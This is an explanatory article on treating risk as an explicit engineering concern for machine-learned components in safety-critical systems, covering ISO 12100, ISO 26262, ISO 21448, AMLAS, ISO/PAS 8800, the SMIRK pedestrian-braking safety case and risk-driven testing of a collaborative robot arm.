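# Risk as a first-class concern in engineering AI-based systems

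## What risk means when a system contains a learned component

Engineers now build machine-learned (ML) components into robots, vehicles, aircraft and other systems that can hurt people. An ML component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some researchers want risk to be a first-class concern in deciding what such a component must do, how to build it and when it is safe enough to use. Engineers would represent risk as a distinct object in the system model, measure it, link it to requirements and tests, and revise it as evidence arrives.

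*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm at the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia Research in Bolzano that sorts objects on a conveyor belt by shape and colour. An operator works beside the arm and teaches it by demonstration. The paper also reports a simulation of a similar robot, in which a camera feeds a neural network trained to detect the moving objects and the operator's hands. The network's output goes to the controller that moves the arm, which must brake the arm when a hand comes too close. If the network misses a hand, the controller gets no signal to brake.

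The basic vocabulary of safety work fits this case well. If the arm strikes the operator's hand, the operator suffers *harm*. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the basic international standard for designing safe machines, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. It does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment. ML components are also used in systems that can do other kinds of damage, so it is more useful to define harm more widely, as injury, damage or loss of rights affecting people, property or the environment.

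A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The arm is in such a state when it moves at speed and its controller has no information about the hand next to it, even if the operator happens to pull the hand away in time. (ISO 12100 has a slightly different usage. There a hazard is any potential source of harm, so the moving arm counts as one all day long, and a "hazardous situation" begins when a person is exposed to it.)

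In safety work, *risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, but the definition doesn't require it. A bruise every week and a crushed finger every ten years could give the same product, yet few people would treat them alike. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protective measures. ISO 12100 separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after everyone's, including those of the factory that trains the staff and sets up the workplace.

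A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what a system or component must do, or avoid, to keep risk acceptable. For the robot, one requirement is that the arm must stop before it comes within a protective distance of the operator. ISO/TS 15066, the specification the Bolzano group works from, sets out this method for collaborative robots. The revised ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has since incorporated the specification, as The Robot Report describes. The requirement applies only to the arm, so someone still has to work out how often the network may miss a hand, at what range and in what light.

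An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim about a system, such as that it is acceptably safe. The claim here might be that the operator is safe while reaching over the belt. The argument would cover the camera, the controller and the brakes, and the evidence would include simulation runs and measured stopping distances.

### Two meanings of the word

Outside safety engineering, "risk" often has a different meaning. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The notes to that definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, define an effect as any deviation from the expected. An effect can be positive, negative or both, and can result in opportunities as well as threats.

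The two meanings lead to different assessments of the same design change. If the factory runs the belt faster, the operator is more likely to get hurt, but the line may sort more objects per hour. Under the safety definition, only the possible injury is a risk, so the risk assessment leaves out the extra output. Under ISO 31000, both are uncertain effects on something the factory wants, so an analyst can record them side by side. The second meaning appeals to people who build ML systems because they put a neural network into a robot to gain something from it.

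The US standards institute NIST uses both a broad definition of risk and a narrow one. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI risk management framework, NIST adapts the ISO 31000 idea that impacts can be good or bad, then gives a separate formula for the bad ones, based on the magnitude and likelihood of harm. NIST explained in an early concept paper that it chose the broader definition to get a more comprehensive view of a system's possible effects, including good ones. It is now revising the framework.

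A serious objection to the broad meaning concerns whose objectives count. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, notes that managing risks to an organisation's objectives differs fundamentally from addressing the risks that an AI system poses to individuals. If a faster belt increases a factory's output but injures an operator, recording both results as "effects on objectives" can hide the fact that the factory benefits while the operator is harmed.

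ISO 12100 also accounts for benefits. It requires designers to consider four factors in a fixed order of preference: the safety of the machine, its ability to perform its function, its usability, and its cost.

Adigun and colleagues lean towards the broad meaning. Events in their risk model can have a positive or negative impact on goals, and they write about realising the opportunities that ML promises. But their example of a positive event is a successful stop before a collision, which avoids a harm and hardly counts as a benefit. A better example would be the flexibility of an arm that an operator can teach by demonstration. It seems cleaner to keep "risk" for harm and to call a possible benefit, with its own likelihood and size, an *opportunity*. An engineer can then model the two separately.

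### The ISO 12100 loop, applied to the robot

ISO 12100 gives the designer five actions to take in order. On the robot they might look like this:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that one could reasonably foresee. The intended use is sorting at a stated belt speed with an operator present. Foreseeable misuse includes the operator lunging for an object that is about to fall off the belt.
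2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose someone to them, such as a moving arm with the operator's hands over the belt.
3. Estimate the risk of each, which means judging how bad the injury would be and how probable it is.
4. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it has to come down.
5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk. Changes to the design itself come first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions.

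The designer then repeats the process, because a protective measure can create new hazards or leave too much risk behind. The standard assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. The process ends when the residual risk is tolerable. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a companion report on applying the standard, defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. Applying this definition requires a risk acceptance criterion, a statement of when residual risk is low enough.

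Adigun and colleagues compress the loop into three phases (identify hazards, evaluate risk, reduce risk) and do the evaluation largely in a simulator. In one simulation, they raised the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm moved faster to keep up, which enlarged the zone that the operator must stay out of. The arm and the objects fell out of step, and the last object dropped off the end of the belt. The operator's left hand was now very close to the arm and partly outside the camera's view. Changing one working condition had made a safe arrangement unsafe, even though no part had broken.

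In another example, light below 100 lux made violations very likely. The obvious remedies are to change the surroundings, by guaranteeing better lighting in the work area, or to change the component, by retraining the network on images like those it got wrong. After either change, the engineer returns to the start of the loop.

Whether this loop is enough for ML is disputed. The ISO committee behind ISO 12100 published a short report on this question, *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021). It concludes that the method can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, as long as the AI works within limits that the manufacturer has specified. The main example is a driverless factory vehicle that chooses its own routes. Physical guards no longer separate it from people, so the report relies on sensors that detect bystanders and slow or stop the vehicle.

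Yet the scope of the same report excludes AI in safety-related sensors. A camera whose neural network must detect hands so that the arm can brake is such a sensor, so the committee's confidence does not extend to the robot in Bolzano. The standard is also being revised. A draft from October 2025, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to what designers must consider when identifying hazards, and rewrites the part on software. The German standards body lists a further draft from July 2026, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), with public comment open until 14 September.

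### What learning from data changes

Engineers can check a conventional component against its written specification. For an ML component, training examples take over that role, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete. The missing part is also hard to write down. A person understands "detect every hand", but there is no formal definition, in terms of pixels, of an image that contains a hand. Safety therefore depends on assuming smoothness, which means that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. This is hard to achieve with some learning algorithms.

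Errors also never reach zero. Some come from the signal, since a hand in poor light may be ambiguous to any observer. Others come from the training. The data may have gaps, the people who labelled the images may have made mistakes, and trained models tend to do worse on rare cases than on common ones. A network may also rely on an accidental cue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to depend on snow in the background. A hand detector could similarly depend on sleeve colour, pass every test, and then fail when somebody wears a different colour.

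When a network misses a hand in one camera image, it is far more likely to miss it in the next, because images taken a fraction of a second apart share the same light, the same glove and the same angle. Taking many images therefore does less to make up for errors than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose the network misses a hand in one image out of a hundred. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same hand in five successive images only once in ten billion cases (0.01⁵). Because they are correlated, designers have to assume that the network will sometimes stay wrong for long enough to matter, and build the rest of the system accordingly.

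The third change is that an ML component's performance can change after release, because it depends on the conditions the component meets. Engineers call a mismatch between training data and later data *distribution shift*. The National Academies name three causes: training data that cover some part of the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) too thinly, simulated training data that differ from reality, and cases that were rare in training but become common in use.

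An example with invented numbers shows how strong this last effect can be. Suppose the network misses a hand in 0.1% of images in good light and 20% in dim light, and the light is dim 1% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. If a lamp fails and the light is dim 10% of the time, the miss rate rises to about 2.1%, seven times as high, even though the network has not changed.

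Adigun and colleagues also expect different operators to behave differently around the robot arm, and a person's reliance on it to vary over time. Their robot keeps learning to sort while it works, so part of the component changes after release, and poor learning can make the arm move in ways the operator does not expect. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. Some of the necessary assumptions cannot be checked in advance. For example, an engineer can measure how well a system flags unfamiliar objects only by testing it on ones that somebody has already thought of, and the National Academies note that no test before deployment can show that these represent the ones the system will encounter.

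A risk estimate for an ML component holds for certain conditions and may go out of date. That is a good reason to keep revising it, and also a reason to doubt its original accuracy.

### Risk as a first-class concern

In programming, a first-class value is one that a program can store, pass around and operate on like any other. In *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) apply the term to engineering, proposing to treat risk as a "first class concern". Risk then becomes an element of the engineering model, with attributes, thresholds and links to requirements and tests.

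For the robot they write this model in an extended version of RiskML, a language for describing risks. It contains a situation, "close interaction", in which the person and the arm share a space. Attached to the situation are measurable properties of the surroundings and the motion, such as the light level, the speed of the human (0 to 2 metres per second) and the speed of the robot (0.5 to 2). The situation exposes the system to an event, "insufficient distance", which occurs when the gap between human and robot falls below a threshold *x*. The event has a likelihood, and it has an impact on a goal, "contact does not happen". Each situation also maps to scenarios that engineers run in a simulator, and the results feed back into the thresholds and the estimated likelihoods. The aim is to bring known risks below a defined level. (Camilli and colleagues call these scenarios "assurance cases"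 and speak of executing them. In the more usual sense the assurance case is the argument, and the simulation runs are part of its evidence.)

If the risk assessment is kept in a document separate from the design, an entry such as "operator struck by arm: unlikely, serious" stays the same after somebody changes the belt speed, until a person remembers to revise it. In a model of the kind that Camilli and colleagues propose, the speed is linked to the event and the event to its tests, so the engineers can see which scenarios they have to run again. The new results then change the likelihood on which the requirement depends.

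Conventional practice already leads from hazards to risks to safety requirements to tests, and good engineers keep track of those links. The proposal mainly adds a return path, in which test results change the risk estimate and the new estimate determines what to test next. In 2021 this was still a plan, illustrated on one robot. Camilli and colleagues left its applicability and cost-effectiveness in real settings for later work.

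Engineers fall roughly into three camps on these questions. Supporters of extended conventional safety engineering would keep the existing standards, including integrity levels (grades that set how rigorously a team must develop a function), and add rules for data, training and testing. Supporters of risk-driven assurance would keep an explicit risk model up to date and use it to decide what to test, what to change and when to stop. Supporters of system-theoretic hazard analysis see accidents as failures of control in the whole system, including its people and organisations. They look for the ways control can fail, and do not first estimate how likely each one is.

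## Extending conventional safety engineering to machine learning

Supporters of extending conventional safety engineering to machine learning point out that most of a vehicle is not learned. A car that uses a neural network for perception still has brakes, power supplies, wiring and a lot of ordinary code, all of which engineers already know how to make safe. Supporters treat the network as one more component, whose requirements come from outside it. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, states that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers have to supplement them, especially where ML handles perception and decision-making.

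There are good practical reasons to want conventional safety engineering to extend to machine learning. A carmaker buys parts from many suppliers, and a shared standard lets each supplier build to a requirement without knowing the whole car and lets an independent assessor check the result. Work can also start without an accurate forecast of accidents, since engineers need only enough judgement to sort hazards into a few classes. And safety engineers have long dealt with components that work well in some conditions and badly in others by keeping them out of the conditions where they work badly. The engineer George Pappas, quoted by the National Academies, contrasts this with the usual aim in ML of a model that generalises across all environments: "we restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance".

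### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, illustrates the full chain of conventional safety engineering. Functional safety means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

The work begins with a hazard analysis of a vehicle function. For example, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their analysis found two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard when nobody is there ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

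ISO 26262 grades each hazard on severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability by the people involved. These grades determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or the hazard needs an integrity level, from A to D, where D is the strictest. When severity and exposure are both in the top class, a hazard that nearly any driver could control gets a B, and one that hardly any driver could control gets a D. In an automatic brake meant to protect pedestrians, a false alarm can therefore require stricter development than a miss if its effects are harder to control.

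Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause". The goal and all requirements derived from it inherit the hazard's integrity level. The standard arranges the remaining development in a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining system requirements into software requirements, then an architecture, then units of code. They then work up the right side, testing each unit, then the assembled software, then the system, each against the specification at the same level on the left. If they do this work properly, an assessor can trace any line of code back to a hazard.

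At each step the standard lists methods and grades them by integrity level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of error handling in the software architecture. At level C the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation, in which the system keeps working with reduced function when something fails. At level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

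For random hardware failures, the standard also sets numerical targets, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D. It sets no limit on how often software may fail, because a software fault is a design mistake. The same input in the same state triggers the fault every time, so careful work can find and remove it. This approach is sensible for conventional code but awkward for a neural network that still misses one hand in a hundred when everyone has done their work correctly.

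### The 4+1 principles

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identify five principles common to software safety standards. They call these the "4+1" principles, because the fifth governs the other four, and describe them as the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. Each principle is hard to apply when the software is learned from data.

1. Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. "Identify pedestrians" does this in outline, and Salay and colleagues accept that engineers can state such a high-level requirement completely and trace it to a hazard. But the component will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to say how often it may be wrong, and an integrity level doesn't supply that number.
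2. The intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down. A programmer splits a requirement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to code. Nobody can split "pedestrian" that way, so the breakdown ends in requirements on data and in performance metrics, and it is hard to tell how a given score on a metric translates into injuries.
3. The software must satisfy its requirements. Tests of an ML component yield an estimated error rate, and the rate on the road can differ from it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing on its own is insufficient for assurance.
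4. Engineers must find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. In code, reviewers can look for it by reading. They can't read a trained network in the same way, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure.
5. Confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk. ISO 26262 achieves that by prescribing more methods at higher integrity levels, but some of those methods have nothing to act on in a network.

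The missing number under the first principle is probably the most serious of these gaps, because better data and tests can't fill it. A team can measure a 3% miss rate very precisely and still not know whether it is acceptable.

### ISO 26262's methods against ML in 2017

Salay and colleagues quantified the problem with prescribed methods, using the standard's first edition from 2011. Its part on software contains 75 techniques, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. The researchers checked each of these 34 against ML components.

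Some techniques, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, carried over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also carried over, since an engineer can break links in a network or change its weights at random. Other techniques needed adapting. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, can't be used directly on a network that nobody can read. About 40% did not apply at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained model. The techniques that were both highly recommended and directly usable clustered at the lower integrity levels, where they are least needed.

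The 40% counts techniques, and some techniques contribute far more to safety than others, so it does not measure how much safety is lost. Salay and colleagues also point out that the list favours languages such as C and Java, which creates difficulties for other mature styles of programming too. They proposed stating each requirement by its purpose. For example, instead of the rule about variable names, the standard could require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer.

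Several of their other recommendations have aged well. They wanted specifications for training sets, with measures of coverage, and partial specifications wherever possible. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, the system can discard taller detections. They doubted that more data would ever bring the error rate low enough for high integrity levels, so they called for fault tolerance, such as using two pedestrian detectors built from different models and training sets and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

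Salay and colleagues advised against "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands, because such a system has no stable parts for an assessor to examine. Developers built them anyway, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) discusses how to argue for the safety of vision-language-action models, which combine vision, language and driving in one learned system.

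### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues objected that a car can crash without any malfunction, for example when a driver stops watching the road because the steering assistance seems more capable than it is. The faster conveyor belt in Bolzano was a similar case.

ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, deals with these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its two central concepts are the functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the system was specified or able to do, and the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the shortfall into hazardous behaviour. For example, a car's network may detect people poorly against a bright background. A low sun behind a pedestrian can trigger this insufficiency, but the car may drive for months before it encounters that condition.

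Borg and colleagues summarise the process as a loop. Engineers specify the function, analyse its risks and look for triggering conditions. If the expected response to those conditions is unacceptable, they modify the function, perhaps by using a better sensor or narrowing the operational design domain. They then verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. They stop when the remaining chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

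This lets the safety process address ML errors without treating them as malfunctions. It leaves open how a team would know that the unknown scenarios have become rare enough, which is a hard statistical problem.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 works at the level of the whole function and says little about how to train a network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, fills in that part. It is a method for building the section of a safety case that concerns the ML component. (A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is safe.)

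AMLAS has six stages. The team first defines the component's scope and the system safety requirements that apply to it. It turns these into ML safety requirements on performance and robustness, then derives data requirements and collects three separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. In the fourth stage, it trains the model and checks it on the internal test data. In the fifth, it verifies the model on data that had no influence on training. Finally, it integrates the model and tests the whole system in its operational design domain. Every stage produces evidence and a piece of argument, 34 items in all, and the team returns to an earlier stage if any result is bad. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) have since published a journal version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

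In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for the car industry. It concentrates on ML and applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO intends it to support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers use it alongside older standards such as ISO 26262, which still governs hardware faults and conventional design faults, including those in the computer that runs the neural network.

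*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses a case study on estimating a battery's state of charge to show which documents apply to which parts of a system. It first identifies the parts that ISO 26262 can cover unchanged, then applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors.

The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 resembles AMLAS but requires stricter record-keeping. Each refined requirement must trace either to a safety requirement that the vehicle's designers set for the AI system or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. The team must analyse its datasets for gaps that could lead to a requirement violation, much as it would analyse a circuit for failures. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the designers of the rest of the vehicle. *The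 Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that insufficiencies found during operation also feed into the requirements, which can therefore change after the car is on sale.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk acceptance criterion down into error rates that a team can verify, and has assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but may ask the human to take over. Teams therefore lack the target error rates that they need to apply ISO/PAS 8800's guidance. The paper also reports that its statistical methods are largely usable whether or not a component is learned, which suggests that the gap is in safety engineering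 for automated driving generally.

ISO's committee has already reopened the specification. Its status changed to "to be revised" in ISO's records on 10 February 2026.

### From missed stop signs to video frames

Hawkins (2025) worked through one example of the lifecycle in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. The component is a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in video from a car's camera. Its output goes to a database of nearby objects, which a separate component uses to choose what the car does.

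The derivation starts at the vehicle level. A safety analysis sets a limit on how many stop signs the car can miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose the limit is one. The engineers then estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. If the estimate is 100, the car's probability of missing any given sign can be at most 1%.

The network, however, processes frames of video, and each sign appears in many frames as the car approaches, so the network has many chances to detect it. The system architect uses the frame rate and the rules of the decision component to calculate how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking to calculate the distance at which detection must have happened. The first safety requirement is therefore that the network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one exists within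 80 metres.

Deriving a per-frame requirement from a per-sign target requires an assumption about how errors in different frames are correlated. Suppose the network misses a sign in 5% of frames, and the car has ten usable frames of each sign and misses the sign only if the network misses it in all ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing a sign is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, which is roughly 100 billion times lower than the hypothetical target of 1% per sign. If the errors fully coincide, so that the network either sees a sign in every frame or never sees it, the probability is 5%, which is five times the target.

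The true figure will lie somewhere between these two, depending on how many signs are hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of signs are faded or half hidden and the network misses them in 90% of frames, while it misses the others in about 4%. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of missing a sign in all ten frames is now 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35%, and almost all the missed signs are hard ones. So the team needs to know how common hard signs are, which they can't work out from a rate averaged over frames. They would have to test on whole approaches to signs and count the signs missed.

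*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work on pedestrian detection that treats such a link as a contract, in which the component guarantees a measured performance as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. A contract for stop signs would need a limit on how much missed detections may cluster, which the 95% requirement lacks.

A car that stops because of a false detection may be hit from behind. The second requirement is that the network must be right in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign (Hawkins's wording is a little ambiguous, but this seems to be the meaning). At ten frames per second, a 1% error rate would produce a false detection every ten seconds on average. The decision component therefore has to require agreement between several frames, or check the car's position against a map. Requiring more agreement also makes it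 easier to miss a real sign, so neither figure is very informative without the decision component's rules.

The third requirement is that the network estimate a sign's position to within 1.2 metres. Otherwise the car might obey a sign meant for traffic on another road.

Hawkins then combines missed signs, false signs and the overlap between predicted and true boxes into a single score that developers can train against. This score, the mean average precision, must be at least 0.90. To justify the threshold, Hawkins asks for evidence that a box bad enough to fall below this threshold also violates the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument also needs the converse, that a sign more than 1.2 metres out of place always produces a bad score.

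The network must maintain this score across six features of the surroundings: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four grades, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or about 1,200 per class, which is too few to show every class in all the combinations even once. The images also come from Germany, but the car is for British roads. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use and adds synthetic fog, rain and glare to make up for missing weather.

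People outside the development team then verify the chosen model on their own data, with extra images of difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If that is not enough, the team can gather more data or redesign the component. It can also ask the vehicle's designers to keep the car out of thicker fog, and being able to return a problem to an earlier stage like this is one of the best arguments for keeping the chain.

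### The SMIRK safety case

Hawkins's example is illustrative and omits most of the measurements. Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK from start to finish and published the software, the data and all 34 items of evidence.

The operational design domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, and meets at most one pedestrian at a time. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the image if it looks too unlike the training data. This check is the main defence against ghost braking. If the image also passes a few common-sense checks, such as that the pedestrian is not in mid-air, the car brakes at full force.

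Borg and colleagues adapted many of their requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, in which Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues worked on a similar problem. The requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK worked well with this figure, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The stop-sign example leaves the vehicle-level figure blank, and SMIRK starts from a figure below that level.

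All the data came from the simulator, which produced 4,928 scenarios with one of eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team trained the main network on three of the figures and kept three others (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) for verification. Engineers from a different company ran the verification on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
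|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement once the anomaly detector is in place, but one of these passes is doubtful. The written requirement is that the system miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, which would allow 1% of sequences to fail. The limit in the test report is 3%. The measured failure rate was 2.3%, which is within the report's limit but more than twice the requirement's.

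The same figures show that misses cluster strongly. Within 80 metres, the network alone missed a pedestrian in about 0.14% of the images that contained one. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share is about 70 times higher. These results come from a simulator with perfect weather, and misses are unlikely to be more independent on a real road.

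The anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real people. It added 2,762 missed images, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of those were of the road worker. The training data contained no road workers, so the detector classified him as an anomaly. In SMIRK, an object rejected once also stays rejected, whatever later frames contain. This removes the benefit of having many frames, since a single wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter.

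A safety case needs both full system tests and tests on images alone, because either kind can mislead by itself. In the full system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. It never braked for a shape in the other 13 scenarios. SMIRK passed all four scenarios with the road worker, so these tests did not reveal the weakness that shows up in the image tests. In the image tests, many of the network's "false" detections were real pedestrians with a badly drawn box around them, and braking would have been right.

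Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated world contained only what they put in it, so the network had very few examples of objects other than people. All pedestrians also had the same radar signature. They did not study how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one. Because their industrial partners were wary of liability, the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The safety case is still valuable because it is open. An outsider can find the road worker in the published tables, which would be impossible with most commercial safety cases.

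Researchers still use SMIRK as a reference point. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites it, as does the work on vision-language-action models. Researchers at the University of York have turned to the derivation that SMIRK left out. The university's list of research papers includes an October 2025 case study by Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and colleagues on defining traceable safety requirements for an ML component in automotive perception.

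## Using an explicit risk model to choose requirements and tests

SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy was not linked to a tolerable number of collisions. Supporters of risk-driven assurance would use a risk model to set such figures and revise them after testing. Matteo Camilli, Michael Felderer, Jubril Adigun and colleagues have worked on such a process since 2021. Their first example was the sorting robot in Bolzano.

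Parts of the idea appear in the spiral model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in the 1980s. A project goes through repeated cycles, and in each one the team chooses its next activity based on the risk that most threatens the project. For example, if nobody knows whether users will accept a design, the team builds a prototype before writing a full specification. Boehm was mostly concerned with project failures, such as software that arrives late or that nobody wants, rather than injuries.

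In goal-oriented risk analysis, analysts start from what people want a system to achieve and look for what could prevent it. Yudistira Asnar and colleagues linked goals, events and treatments in three layers, so that an analyst can trace each treatment to the event it affects and the goal it protects. In 2012, Antoine Cailliau and Axel van Lamsweerde attached a probability to each obstacle (a condition that stops a goal from being met) to work out how often the goal will fail.

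An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a requirement. Suppose the goal is that the arm stops before contact, and there are two independent obstacles: the camera misses the hand in 100 of every 100,000 approaches, and the brake fails in one. The goal then fails in about 101 of every 100,000 approaches, almost always because of the camera. If people will accept at most 10 failures, the camera may miss the hand in at most about nine. An integrity level does not supply such a number, although the number is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it.

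The third precursor is risk-based testing. *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* (Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker, 2018) defines it as using risk assessments to guide every phase of a test process. Testers estimate how likely each part of a system is to fail and how bad the failure would be, then spend most of their effort on the parts with the highest risk.

### The elements of the model

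Camilli and colleagues took RiskML from earlier work on the risks of adopting open-source software and added the concept of a domain feature, a measurable property of the surroundings that affects how the ML component behaves.

| Element | Meaning | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Something a stakeholder wants to obtain or keep | Contact does not happen |
| Situation | Circumstances in which a risk is possible | Close interaction |
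| Indicator | A characteristic that marks the situation | Human and robot share a space (true or false) |
| Domain feature | A measurable property of the surroundings | Light level, speed of the human |
| Event | A change in circumstances that affects a goal | Insufficient distance |
| Condition | A measurable test of whether the event has occurred | Distance below a threshold *x* |

Domain features are probably the most useful part of the model. They let an engineer separate a slow reach in good light from a fast reach in poor light, instead of treating both as "operator near the arm" with a single likelihood. The two may be very different tasks for the neural network.

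The threshold *x* rises with the arm's speed, because a faster arm needs more room to stop. Suppose the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt, whatever its speed, while the operator's hand approaches at 2 metres per second. The hand covers 0.8 metres in that time. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers about 0.13 metres, so *x* is about 0.93 metres. At 2 metres per second the arm covers 0.5 metres, and *x* rises to 1.3 metres. A hand one metre away is therefore outside the zone at the lower speed but inside it at the higher speed, which is why the faster belt could make a safe arrangement unsafe.

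The goals form a hierarchy in which "contact does not happen" supports "successful collaboration", which supports "trust built". A separate branch covers the robot's learning on the job. There, the situation "online training" exposes the system to the event "poor AI quality", which damages the goal "accurate learning" and, through it, "human needs respected". A simulator can measure distance but not trust, so the links to the upper goals depend on the modeller's judgement. These links help explain why a test matters, but they are of little use for calculation.

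In the first version of the model, events had only negative impacts on goals. The later version also records successful stops, so testers can compare runs where the protection worked with runs where it failed.

The treatment of severity is weaker. Camilli and colleagues treat an event's impact as high unless the modeller states otherwise. If every impact is high, likelihood alone determines the ranking of risks, and a brush against a sleeve ranks as high as an equally likely crushed hand. An engineer who wants to use the model for safety would have to specify the impact of each event.

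### From a situation to a rule

The process for testing the robot runs roughly as follows:

1. The engineers take a situation from the model and build a simulated scenario that satisfies its indicators. The ranges of its domain features define the space of settings to explore.
2. They run the whole robot in the simulator under many settings and monitor the conditions attached to each event.
3. A search algorithm uses the results to choose settings that are more likely to cause a violation.
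4. The engineers label each run as a violation or not, and fit a decision tree to the labels.
5. They read rules off the tree, such as "if the light is below 100 lux, a violation is very likely".
6. They restrict the surroundings or retrain the network, update the likelihoods in the model, and start again.

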